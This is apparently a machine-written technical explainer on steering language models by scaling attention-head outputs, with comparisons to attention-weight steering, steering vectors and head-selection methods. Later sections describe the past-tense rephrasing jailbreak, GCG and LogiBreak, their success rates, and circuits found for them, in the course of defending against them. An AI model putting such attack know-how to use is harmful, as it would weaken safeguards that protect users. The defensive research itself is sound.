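# Steering language models by re-weighting attention heads: fixed and input-dependent coefficients

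## Attention heads and what it means to re-weight them

Attention-head re-weighting changes a language model's behaviour by multiplying the outputs of some of its attention heads by chosen numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, has hundreds or thousands of these heads. Each head collects information from earlier parts of the text and adds a vector to the model's working state. A multiplier of 2 doubles that vector, 0 removes it, and a negative number reverses its direction. The multipliers can stay the same for every prompt, or a small extra computation can set them for each input.

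Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, has about 1.24 billion weights but only 512 attention heads (Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*), so a complete setting of the multipliers is a list of 512 numbers.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model turns each token of text, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a series of additions, in which each layer reads the current vector at a token position, performs a computation, and adds the result back. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream.

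Each layer adds to the vector at each token position in two stages. The attention block, which contains the heads, moves information between positions. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which are the model's probabilities for the next token.

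### One head, step by step

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. At the last token, just before the answer, a head does the following.

An attention head multiplies the residual vector at a token's position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a short vector called the query. It multiplies the residual vectors at this position and all earlier ones by a second matrix, $W_K$, to get one key per token, and by a third, $W_V$, to get one value per token. The dot product of the query with a key measures how well that key's token matches the query. The head divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in a key, then applies softmax to get the attention weights, one per token, which sum to one. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, called this procedure scaled dot-product attention.

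Next the head averages the value vectors, weighted by the attention weights. If "London" has a weight of 0.7 and all the other tokens share the remaining 0.3, the average consists mostly of the value vector for "London". This average is the head output. It has fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so a fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$, maps it to the full width before the model adds it to the stream.

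Most descriptions of the transformer present the last step differently. They lay all the head outputs of a layer end to end and multiply the long vector by one large $W_O$. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) explains why the result is the same: one can cut $W_O$ into blocks, one for each head, project every head output through its own block, and add up the results. Writing $a_h(x)$ for the projected contribution of head $h$, given the layer's input $x$, the attention block's update to the residual stream $r$ is

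$$r' = r + \sum_h a_h(x).$$

The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that modern models apply before each block. Re-weighting puts a coefficient in front of each term:

$$r' = r + \sum_h c_h\, a_h(x).$$

When every $c_h$ equals 1, the model is unchanged. Oikarinen and colleagues write the coefficient as $1 + \beta_h$ and start every $\beta_h$ at zero, so their procedure begins with the original model. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, use a single number $s$ for a small chosen group of heads and leave the other coefficients at 1. In both methods, the coefficient multiplies the head's entire contribution at that position. Because the output projection is linear, multiplying before or after it gives the same result.

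### Two other edits that go by similar names

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to intervene on a head. Replacing the head's query changes which tokens it matches, replacing its keys and values changes what it retrieves, and replacing its contribution changes what it writes to the residual stream. Re-weighting in the sense above also acts on the head's contribution, but "attention reweighting" is also a common name for edits to the attention weights themselves.

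The best-known method of that sort is PASTA, from Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*. A user marks part of a prompt, such as an instruction. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all the unmarked tokens by 0.01 and then rescales all the weights to sum to one. An instruction that had 10% of a head's attention would then have about 92% (0.1 divided by 0.109). To pick the heads, Zhang and colleagues steered each one alone on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept those that ranked near the top on every task.

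On four tasks with LLaMA-7B, the average score was 67.3 with a plain prompt, 73.5 with three worked examples in the prompt, and 95.5 with PASTA. The 95.5 came from choosing heads with labelled examples from the task under test. When Zhang and colleagues chose heads using only the other three tasks, PASTA scored 85.9, which is a better guide to its value on a new task. The choice of heads mattered a great deal. On a task that asked for output in a particular data format, steering every head did worse than leaving the model alone.

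PASTA is also slow because it needs the full table of attention weights, so it can't use fast implementations such as FlashAttention, which save time by not building that table. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with SEKA, which edits the keys of the marked tokens before the model computes any attention weights. The edit is $k' = k + gPk$, where $P$ is a matrix that picks out directions associated with relevance and $g$ sets the strength. Li and colleagues derive $P$ by comparing the keys of the same text followed by a relevant question and by an irrelevant one.

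In a timing test on an 8-billion-parameter model, SEKA added 0.03 seconds per sample and PASTA added 1.03. On CounterFact, which tests whether a model follows a new fact in its prompt over an outdated one, Qwen3-14B scored 37.6 without steering, 76.8 with PASTA and 98.9 with SEKA. PASTA did slightly better than SEKA on a pronoun-rewriting task with a smaller Qwen model. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) applies attention-weight steering to deliberately obscured program code, steering about a quarter of the heads in each layer it edits.

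PASTA changes the mixture of values a head delivers, because it shifts the attention weights while keeping their sum at one. Output scaling keeps the mixture and changes how much of it reaches the residual stream. V-Steer, from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), multiplies the stored values of chosen tokens and does not rescale afterwards. If the multiplier were the same for every token, it would factor out of the average and V-Steer would be output scaling. Because the multiplier differs between tokens, V-Steer's effect is closer to PASTA's.

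The other related method is the steering vector, which *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) defines as a constant vector added to a model's hidden states while it runs. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, which is to run the model on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtract one set of activations from the other, and add the difference back during generation. A steering vector can therefore push the residual stream in a direction that no head was producing, whereas a multiplier can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what a head already writes.

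### What "training-free" means

Papers on steering often call methods "training-free" even when they learn something from data. *IDEEA* (2026), which presents one such method, defines the term as changing behaviour without updating any model parameters. It then describes the usual procedure, which begins by collecting activations from a labelled dataset. Li and colleagues likewise call SEKA training-free, although they learn its matrices from example prompts.

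The contradiction goes away once we separate the model's own weights from the numbers used to steer it. The weights stay frozen, while the steering coefficients, directions or matrices are new and may well come from data. Oikarinen and colleagues freeze every weight, attach one coefficient $\beta_h$ to each head, and fit these coefficients by gradient descent on as few as ten labelled examples. They call this fine-tuning, though someone who cares mainly about the original weights could fairly call it training-free.

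Multiplying a head's contribution by a constant is the same as multiplying that head's block of $W_O$ by the constant, as Su and colleagues point out. Oikarinen and colleagues note that the fitted coefficients can be merged into $W_O$, after which the edited model takes no extra computation to run. Merging changes the stored weights, so "frozen" describes the model while the coefficients are being chosen, but not necessarily the deployed model. Coefficients that vary with the input cannot be merged this way, because a stored matrix is the same for every prompt.

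Whether a method needs gradients matters more to anyone who wants to use it. A gradient gives the rate at which the model's error changes as each coefficient changes, and computing it takes a backward pass through the network. Su and colleagues score the heads using only forward passes, then set their single multiplier by hand, using −1 to suppress a concept or trying 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to amplify it. Trial and error works when there are one or two numbers to set. With 512 separate coefficients, even two candidate values for each would give $2^{512}$ combinations, so methods that adjust every head individually tend to use gradient descent. This requires enough memory for backward passes and a measure of error that captures the desired behaviour.

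### From masking heads to learned multipliers

The earliest multipliers were used to switch heads off. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested how many heads a trained model needs by multiplying each head by 1 or 0, without retraining. In an English-to-French translation model, they removed the 96 self-attention heads of the encoder (the half that reads the source sentence) one at a time. Only 8 removals made a statistically significant difference to BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, and 4 of those raised it. This matters for steering because if removing a head can improve the output, 1 is not always the best coefficient.

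Deleting many heads together did more damage. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model, and about 40% in the language model BERT, before scores fell noticeably. They used gradients to decide the order of removal, although the mask values were always 0 or 1.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, made the mask learnable. Each head had a gate between 0 and 1, independent of the input sentence, and a penalty pushed the gates towards zero. On English-to-Russian translation they pruned 38 of 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The last heads pruned tended to have recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a word in a particular grammatical relation. The share pruned is much larger than the 20% that Michel and colleagues reached, but Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's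 weights during pruning. The remaining heads could therefore adapt, which makes the result weak evidence about what a frozen model can do without.

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) scaled heads instead of deleting them, to control whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. Each of their 62,992 prompts gave a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. They measured how far each head's contribution favoured the remembered answer over the one in the prompt. In Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 384 heads, they chose one head that consistently favoured the remembered answer, tried a range of multipliers for it on a small tuning set, and selected −0.7. Over the full set of prompts, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share that followed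 memory fell from 43% to 4%.

Scaling the same head up had less effect, raising remembered answers only from 43% to 50%. The edit also didn't carry over to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact. With the same head and multiplier, answers from memory and answers from context both became rarer, and invalid answers became more common. When Yu and colleagues examined the head's weights, they found that it mainly promoted geographical words, so it is probably closer to a geography head than to a general switch between memory and context.

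Yu and colleagues found a head first and then tuned its multiplier. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) combines the two steps by attaching learnable scalars throughout a frozen model and using gradient descent to determine which ones should move away from 1. Each scalar multiplies the combined output of a whole attention or feed-forward block at a particular token position, so the method cannot adjust individual heads. Oikarinen and colleagues did that two years later. Tying each scalar to a token position also limits the method to prompts of a fixed length. A second version, DynScalar, removes this limit by computing each scalar from the activation vector it multiplies.

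## What a constant multiplier does to a head's contribution

Give one head $h$ the coefficient $c$ and leave every other head at 1. Subtracting the original update of the residual stream from the re-weighted one cancels every term except that head's:

$$\Delta r = c\,a_h(x) - a_h(x) = (c-1)\,a_h(x).$$

Multiplying a head's output $a_h(x)$ by a constant $c$ adds $(c-1)a_h(x)$ to the residual stream. This change lies along $a_h(x)$ and is $|c-1|$ times as long, so a fixed coefficient has different effects on different prompts and on different tokens within a prompt. If the head's output is ten times as large at one token as at another, the change is also ten times as large.

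When several heads in one layer have coefficients, their changes add up to $\sum_h (c_h-1)\,a_h(x)$. This sum is not exact across layers, because an edit in layer 5 alters the stream that a head in layer 10 reads. The formula also assumes that the model adds the attention block's output directly to the stream. The open model families Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalise that output first, so increasing one head's coefficient usually shrinks the contributions of the other heads in that layer slightly.

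### Removal, damping, amplification and reversal

A coefficient above 1 strengthens a head, one between 0 and 1 damps it, 0 removes it, and a negative coefficient reverses it. The size of the edit depends on the coefficient's distance from 1. Coefficients of 0 and 2 therefore move the residual stream equally far in opposite directions, and so do −1 and 3. The −0.7 that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick chose for their geography head subtracts 1.7 times the head's contribution, so it is a stronger edit than deleting the head.

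Su and colleagues tested a negative coefficient and a very large positive one on Gemma-2-2B-it, using groups of five heads that they had matched to a concept. With a coefficient of −1 on the "French" heads, the model answered 1.66% of 3,188 French questions in French, down from 85.35%. Amplifying heads had a cruder effect. When they multiplied the "San Francisco" heads by 10,000 and asked for five cities in California, the model listed Los Angeles and then repeated an entry for San Francisco.

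Reversing the "San Francisco" heads suppressed that city, but it also led the model to offer New York, London and Chicago as answers to the same question. Su and colleagues suspect that the concept they had matched the heads to was coarser than its label. Whatever the cause, a single negative multiplier reverses everything a head writes on that input, including the useful part.

### Multiplying compared with adding a vector

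Suppose a head writes (2, 0) on input A, (0.2, 0) on input B and nothing on input C. One edit halves the head's output, and another adds the steering vector (−1, 0).

| Input | Head writes | After halving | After adding (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0.2, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (−0.8, 0) |
| C | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |

On A, the two edits have the same effect. On B, halving changes the first number by only −0.1, while the vector changes it by −1 again and reverses the head's contribution. On C, halving has no effect, while the vector still changes the first number by −1. Scaling would match the vector's effect with a coefficient of 0.5 on A and −4 on B, but no coefficient would match it on C.

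Whether scaling the head or adding a vector is preferable depends on what the head's activity means. If the head writes along this direction only when the model is about to do something unwanted, halving its output makes a correction proportional to that output, while adding a vector also disturbs prompts that needed no correction. If the head is inactive when it should be active, scaling is useless, but adding a vector can work.

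*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early additive method that multiplies a steering vector by an "injection coefficient" and adds the result to a layer's input. The coefficient scales only the added vector, not anything the model computed on the current prompt.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, moved the addition to individual heads. Write $z_h$ for the head output and $W_{O,h}$ for the head's block of the output projection, so that $a_h(x) = z_h W_{O,h}$. Inference-time intervention (ITI) replaces the attention update with

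$$r' = r + \sum_h \left(z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h\right) W_{O,h}.$$

Here $\theta_h$ is a direction for head $h$, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of that head's outputs along the direction, and $\alpha$ is a single strength shared by all the selected heads. For the other heads, $\theta_h$ is zero. The best-performing $\theta_h$ was the head's average output on truthful answers minus its average on false ones, with answers taken from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The added terms don't depend on $x$, so ITI adds the same vector to a head's output at every token.

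On LLaMA-7B, with 5% of the questions as training data, ITI raised a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness from 30.5% to 43.5%. In a further test that tuned the strength separately for each direction, random directions scored 31.2% and the truthful-minus-false direction scored 42.3%, so nearly all the gain came from the choice of direction. Scaling a head's output doesn't allow this choice, because the head supplies the direction.

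ITI uses the same $\alpha$ for every head, which assumes that heads are equally sensitive once $\sigma_h$ has adjusted for their spread. In *Inference-Time Intervention in Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification*, Darm, Xie and Riccardi (2025) found in early experiments that sensitivity differed between heads, and they gave each head its own strength, $\theta_h = \alpha_h v_h$. Their task was to judge whether a spacecraft design meets a written requirement. Using a search on validation data, they chose strengths of 5.6, 5.6 and 13.5 for three heads in layer 14 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

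On 40 test requirements, half of them met, the unedited model accepted most of them. Its precision (the share of its "yes" verdicts that were right) was 0.56, and its recall (the share of met requirements that it recognised) was 0.97. Pushing one head with a strength of 32.4 raised precision to 0.93 and cut recall to 0.25. When Darm and colleagues also took the majority of six answers, precision reached 1.00 and recall fell to 0.07. Since only 20 requirements were met, the perfect precision is based on just one or two correct "yes" verdicts per run. A constant push towards "no" would produce this pattern, much as raising a classifier's threshold would.

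A per-head strength $\alpha_h$ and a per-head coefficient $c_h$ are different edits, despite their similar form. Setting $c_h$ to zero removes the head's contribution, while setting $\alpha_h$ to zero leaves it unchanged. Doubling $\alpha_h$ doubles the push on every input, even where the head's own output was zero.

Two studies compared multiplying and adding under the same training objective. In one, Stoehr and colleagues fitted scalars and steering vectors to the same prompts about capital cities, steering the model towards the right answer and the wrong one in turn. Across a sweep of settings on GPT2-Small, each method produced about half of the best trade-offs between flipping the answer and leaving other tokens alone. At one fixed setting, however, vectors did much better on unseen prompts. Their average shortfall, where 0 means that the intended answer always won, was 0.12, against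 1.57 for scalars. On prompts with a different wording, the shortfall was 2.16 for vectors and 2.66 for scalars, so most of the vectors' lead disappeared. Scalars also require far fewer parameters, with 912 against 1,459,200 in the study's example of a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL. The scalars multiplied whole attention and feed-forward blocks, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about heads.

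Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, did edit head outputs. They allowed both operations at once,

$$z_h' = (1 + g_m m_h)\odot z_h + g_a a_h,$$

where $m_h$ is a vector of scalings, $a_h$ is an added vector (not the contribution $a_h(x)$), $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the learned gates $g_m$ and $g_a$, each between 0 and 1, can switch either edit off for that head. When they tested the operations separately, adding consistently helped more than scaling. Their guess is that scaling changes activations uniformly and so distorts them. That explanation fits a single scalar better than their own scaling, which can differ in every dimension. A simpler possibility follows from the algebra: an added vector can supply something the head does not write, and a task with only 200 training examples may well need that.

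### Merging into the weights, and one number per channel

A fixed coefficient can merge into the output projection at no running cost, because

$$(c\,z_h)\,W_{O,h} = z_h\,(c\,W_{O,h}).$$

ITI's added terms can also be merged into the model. They do not depend on the input, so the vectors for all the heads in a layer add up to one constant, $\alpha\sum_h \sigma_h\theta_h W_{O,h}$, which Li, Patel and colleagues store as a bias of the output projection. ITI chooses a vector for each head, but the edit is one steering vector per layer, and the merged bias does not show which head each part came from. Scaling remains specific to each head because each coefficient multiplies a contribution that the model recomputes for each input.

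Channel-wise scaling replaces the single number $c$ with a vector $s$ that has one entry for each dimension, or channel, of the head output. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, write the algebra out:

$$(z_h \odot s)\,W_{O,h} = z_h\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W_{O,h}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(s)$ is the matrix with $s$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of $s$ multiplies one row of $W_{O,h}$, so this edit merges just as easily. When all the entries are equal, it reduces to scalar scaling.

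Unequal entries in $s$ can change the direction of a head's output. If $z_h = (1, 1)$ and $s = (2, 0)$, the result is (2, 0). A scalar could produce only multiples of (1, 1), such as (2, 2) or (0.5, 0.5). Channel-wise scaling can therefore keep one component of a head's output and discard another, but it requires choosing many more numbers. Llama-3.2-1B has 512 heads with 64 channels each, so a full setting takes 32,768 numbers instead of 512.

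Whether those extra numbers are useful depends on whether individual channels mean anything, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. Rotating a head's value vectors and applying the opposite rotation to $W_{O,h}$ would leave the model's outputs unchanged. Scalar scaling would also work as before, because a scalar commutes with a rotation. But a given $s$ would have a different effect, because each channel would now hold a blend of the old ones. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this assumption when they say activation editing rests on the intuition that models store many properties along individual coordinates.

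Park and colleagues trained channel-wise scaling vectors against a jailbreak that rephrases harmful requests in the past tense. The attack succeeded 42% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Deleting the heads they had linked to the attack reduced this to 29%, and scaling the heads' channels reduced it to 13%. Scaling channels separately may help, but the vectors were trained to stop this attack, while deletion involved no training. A fair test of whether separate channels matter would also train one scalar per head, which their main results don't include.

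### What no constant can do at the edited head

Some limits follow directly from $\Delta r = (c-1)\,a_h(x)$. When $a_h(x)$ is zero, so is the change, whatever the coefficient.

Heads with near-zero output are common. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing, but it can put most of its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, often the first token of the text. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for such heads in 14 models and set their outputs to zero, choosing the heads again on every forward pass. On average, they could remove about 12% of heads while staying within 1% of the original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The figure ranged from 5.8% in a Qwen model to 20.6% in an OLMo 2 model. Measuring the length of head outputs identified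 inactive heads better than looking for heavy attention to the first token, which found less than 5%. But multiple-choice questions are a lenient test, and some of these heads may matter for writing longer answers.

A head that contributes almost nothing on one kind of text may contribute a lot on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) identifies a head that is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on program code from GitHub. Removing it has no effect in some contexts and causes a large drop in performance in others. The derivative of the model's error with respect to $c$ is the dot product of $a_h(x)$ with the gradient at the residual stream, so prompts on which the head is dormant provide almost no information about what its coefficient should be. A bad coefficient could therefore go unnoticed when tuning on prose and later harm performance on code.

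A "silent" head usually still produces a small output, and a coefficient of 10,000 can make it large. That small output need not resemble what the head normally writes.

A scalar also cannot make a head write in a new direction. Channel-wise scaling can change the direction, but not freely, because a channel that holds zero stays at zero. The number of channels in a head further limits the directions it can write in. In Llama-3.2-1B, a head's 64 channels pass through $W_{O,h}$ into a stream with 2,048 dimensions, so the head can reach at most 64 independent directions. ITI adds its vectors before this projection and has the same limit, while a steering vector added directly to the stream can point in any direction.

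The last limit is that if a head writes the same vector for a question about killing a frozen computer process and a question about killing a person, any fixed coefficient changes the head's contribution by the same amount in both cases. Also editing a second head that responds differently to the two questions could separate them. If none of the edited heads responds differently, the chosen coefficients are a compromise, and how much worse they are than the best values for each input depends on how far apart those values are.

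These limits apply only at the edited head. A later head receives the altered residual stream, so the change may activate it or make it respond differently to two inputs that the edited head treated alike.

### Why the final effect is not proportional to the coefficient

At the edited layer, the change is exactly proportional to $c-1$. By the time the model produces a next-token probability, it generally isn't.

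Equal increases in a head's coefficient can have less and less effect, partly because of normalisation. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models that Stoehr and colleagues used, each later attention or feed-forward block rescales the stream before using it. Suppose the stream is (0, 1) without the head, and the head adds (1, 0). Multiplying the head's output by $c$ makes the stream $(c, 1)$, and rescaling that to length one gives a first component of $c/\sqrt{c^2+1}$. This is 0 at $c=0$, 0.71 at $c=1$, 0.89 at $c=2$ and 0.95 at $c=3$. The increases shrink because the head's output already makes up most of the next block's input.

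The example exaggerates the head's share of the stream. If the head's contribution is a tenth as long as the rest of the stream, the curve is still almost straight at $c=3$, where the first component is 0.29 instead of the 0.30 that proportionality would give. At $c=10$ it is 0.71 instead of 1. Normalisation alone explains why very large coefficients stop making a difference, but it explains oddities at coefficients of 2 or 3 less well.

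The later blocks are nonlinear in other ways. A changed query or key passes through a softmax, so a later head can abruptly switch its attention from one token to another. Feed-forward blocks also apply nonlinear functions, and later layers can partly compensate for an edit. Adding a vector does not avoid these effects. As Li, Patel and colleagues increased the strength of ITI, the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose and then fell, and the model increasingly answered "I have no comment", which is truthful but uninformative.

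*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) measured a dose-response curve for a small set of heads. Each prompt asks the model to choose between two people or answer "either". In one example, a festival wants a speaker on Feng Shui and can invite a Chinese person or a Caucasian American with equal experience. The study used 847 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt included the culturally related identity and the other replaced it with an unrelated one. For each prompt, the study computed the log-odds of the "either" answer against the two specific answers. Binding strength is the size of the average difference in these log-odds between the two kinds of prompt, so it measures how strongly the related identity moves the model away from treating both people the same. The experiment does not address whether a model should differentiate in these cases.

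In each of eight models they found two or three heads that contribute to this difference. They then scaled only a part of each head's output:

$$z_h' = z_h^{\text{cut}} + c\,\big(z_h - z_h^{\text{cut}}\big).$$

Here $z_h^{\text{cut}}$ is the output the head would have if the tokens naming the related identity could not attend to the tokens naming the cultural item. A coefficient of 0 cuts only that connection and keeps the rest of the head's output, so the study tests a narrower edit than re-weighting a whole head. The change has the same form as before, $(c-1)$ times the part in brackets, but computing that part requires a second attention calculation for every prompt, and someone has to mark the relevant tokens. The edit therefore cannot be merged into $W_{O,h}$.

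The table gives the percentage change in binding strength relative to $c=1$. "Instruct" models are "base" models with further training to follow instructions.

| Model | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B instruct | −23 | −9 | +8 | +9 |
| Mistral-7B base | −9 | −2 | +13 | +10 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | −13 | −5 | +5 | +7 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | −14 | −6 | +6 | +9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | −16 | −5 | +2 | −2 |
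| Llama-3.1-8B base | −14 | −5 | +9 | +2 |
| Nemo-12B instruct | −12 | −6 | +8 | +11 |
| Nemo-12B base | −17 | −11 | +4 | +3 |

In every model, binding strength falls when the coefficient is below 1 and rises somewhat at 2, so the coefficient can be used to weaken or strengthen binding over that range. The effect is far from proportional, however. In the instruct version of Mistral, removing the connection reduces binding strength by 23%, so a proportional effect would give gains of 23% at $c=2$ and 46% at $c=3$. The measured gains are 8% and 9%. In the instruct version of Llama, binding is stronger than in the unedited model at $c=2$ but weaker at $c=3$.

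The base-model rows should count for less, because a change of several per cent in a base model is tiny in absolute terms. Before any edit, binding strengths are between 0.04 and 0.19 in the base models, compared with 0.91 to 3.45 in the instruct models.

Floro and Benedetto also let the instruct models generate answers. At coefficients of 2 and 3, the share of cultural questions on which the models picked the related identity rose by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. On neutral questions, where the expected answer treats both people the same, accuracy fell by less than a point in three of the models. Llama lost 1.0 point at $c=2$ and 1.7 at $c=3$, where its loss exceeded its gain on cultural questions. At $c=5$, the models gained 2.2 to 4.2 points on cultural questions but lost 1.9 to 5.0 on neutral ones, as they began to differentiate between people without reason.

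## Choosing which heads to re-weight

Floro and Benedetto edited two or three heads in each model. Finding the right ones is hard because Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ ways to pick ten, too many to test. Researchers either score the heads with a measurement that needs less compute and keep the best, or choose them by gradient descent.

### Similarity to a concept vector

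The approach that takes the least computation is to look for heads whose outputs already point in the direction of the target concept. Su and colleagues found their "French" and "San Francisco" heads this way, with a procedure they call Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD).

The first step is to turn the concept into a vector $v$ in the residual stream. For safety, $v$ is the average of the stream over harmful prompts minus the average over harmless ones. For reasoning, it is the average over 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with nothing subtracted. For "French", it is a ready-made direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features.

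They then run a set $D$ of prompts that express the concept through the model and give each head the score

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\cos\big(a_h(x),\,v\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the head's output points in the same direction as $v$, 0 when it is perpendicular to $v$, and −1 when it points in the opposite direction. SAMD keeps the $K$ heads with the highest scores. Scoring the heads takes one forward pass per prompt.

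Su and colleagues set $K$ by sorting the scores and looking for the point where they level off. They chose 5 heads for reasoning and for the sparse-autoencoder concepts, 10 for safety, and 3 for image labels in a vision model. When they repeated the search for four concepts in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, only one of the 20 chosen heads differed from those chosen in the instruction-tuned version.

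SAMD scores heads by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a head's output. Length matters if the head is then re-weighted, because scaling a longer output changes the residual stream more. Suppose $v = (1, 0)$, head A writes (0.01, 0) and head B writes (3, 3). Head A scores 1 and head B scores 0.71, so SAMD ranks A higher. But doubling A's output moves the residual stream by 0.01 along $v$, while doubling B's moves it by 3 along $v$ and by 3 perpendicular to it.

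SAMD also measures only what a head writes directly. A head that affects the answer by changing where a later head attends may write nothing that resembles $v$. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not establish causation, and that a chosen set may include unnecessary heads or miss necessary ones.

### Tracing a circuit

Circuit analysis tries to capture these indirect effects. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge from $u$ to $v$ stands for the part of $v$'s input that comes from $u$. A circuit is a small set of edges that accounts for a particular behaviour.

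Park and colleagues used this approach to find the heads behind the past-tense jailbreak. They reworded each of 100 harmful requests 20 times and sorted the results into two groups. In one, the model refused the present-tense request but complied with the past-tense one. In the other, it refused both.

For the first group, the "clean" run is the past-tense request followed by the model's harmful answer, and the "corrupted" run is the present-tense request followed by a refusal. The direct way to test an edge from $u$ to $v$ is to replace $u$'s contribution to $v$ with its value from the corrupted run and measure how much the output changes. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has more than half a million edges, so testing each one separately would take far too long.

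Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates all these effects together:

$$\text{score}(u\to v) = (z_u - z_u')\cdot \bar g_v, \qquad \bar g_v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_v}\mathcal{L}\big(z' + t_k\,(z-z')\big).$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are $u$'s outputs in the clean and corrupted runs, $x_v$ is the input to $v$, $t_k$ is $k/m$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output distribution has moved. The first factor is how much $u$'s output differs between the runs. The second, $\bar g_v$, is how sensitive $\mathcal{L}$ is to $v$'s input, averaged over $m$ points on the straight line from the corrupted activations to the clean ones. The gradient at a single point can be close to zero even though moving all the way to the other run would change $\mathcal{L}$ a lot. This can happen when a softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token, and averaging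 guards against it.

Park and colleagues used 100 points, kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, and then dropped the weaker ones. They built circuits for the second group in the same way and kept only the heads that appeared in the circuits for successful attacks. This comparison removes heads that respond to any past-tense request, but it could keep heads that respond to a request's subject, because the two groups contain different requests.

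The procedure left 11 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 7 in Qwen2.5-7B, 9 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 in OLMo-2-7B. Deleting them cut the past-tense attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, while deleting the same number of random heads cut it by only 1 or 2. But the chosen heads depend on the attack. In the Llama model, the search found four heads for GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters, and two for LogiBreak, which rewrites requests in formal logic. Only one of those six was among the 11 chosen for the past-tense attack.

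### Fitting gates twice

EAP-IG requires pairs of contrasting prompts, which are hard to construct for a task such as solving varied mathematics problems. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, need only a set of prompts with their target texts. They attach a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1 to every head, freeze the model, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h).$$

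The first term rewards gates that make the target text $y$ more probable. The second uses the inverse sigmoid $\sigma^{-1}$, which increases with $G_h$, so it pushes gates towards 1 when $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 when $\lambda$ is negative. Nam and colleagues clip this term to keep it weaker than the first.

The second term helps distinguish heads the task needs from heads that make no difference. After ordinary fitting, both can have a gate near 1, because fitting has no effect on the gate of an irrelevant head. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates once with $\lambda = 0$, then continue from that point twice, once pushing the gates up (giving $G^+$) and once pushing them down (giving $G^-$). The gates of irrelevant heads move in the direction of the push, while the others resist it.

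| Role of the head | Gate when pushed up | Gate when pushed down | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

Tests on four Llama 3 models supported the labels. Removing facilitating heads made the target text less probable, removing irrelevant ones did almost nothing, and removing interfering ones made it more probable. Mathematics needed many more heads than the other tasks, with about 53% of heads facilitating, compared with 26% for syntax questions and 27% for commonsense questions.

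The labels were much less stable than these averages suggest. When Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting with ten random seeds, 84% of heads were labelled as facilitating or interfering at least once. For syntax, no more than 1.5% of heads in any model were labelled as facilitating every time. The labels were more consistent for mathematics, where that share was between 18% and 38%.

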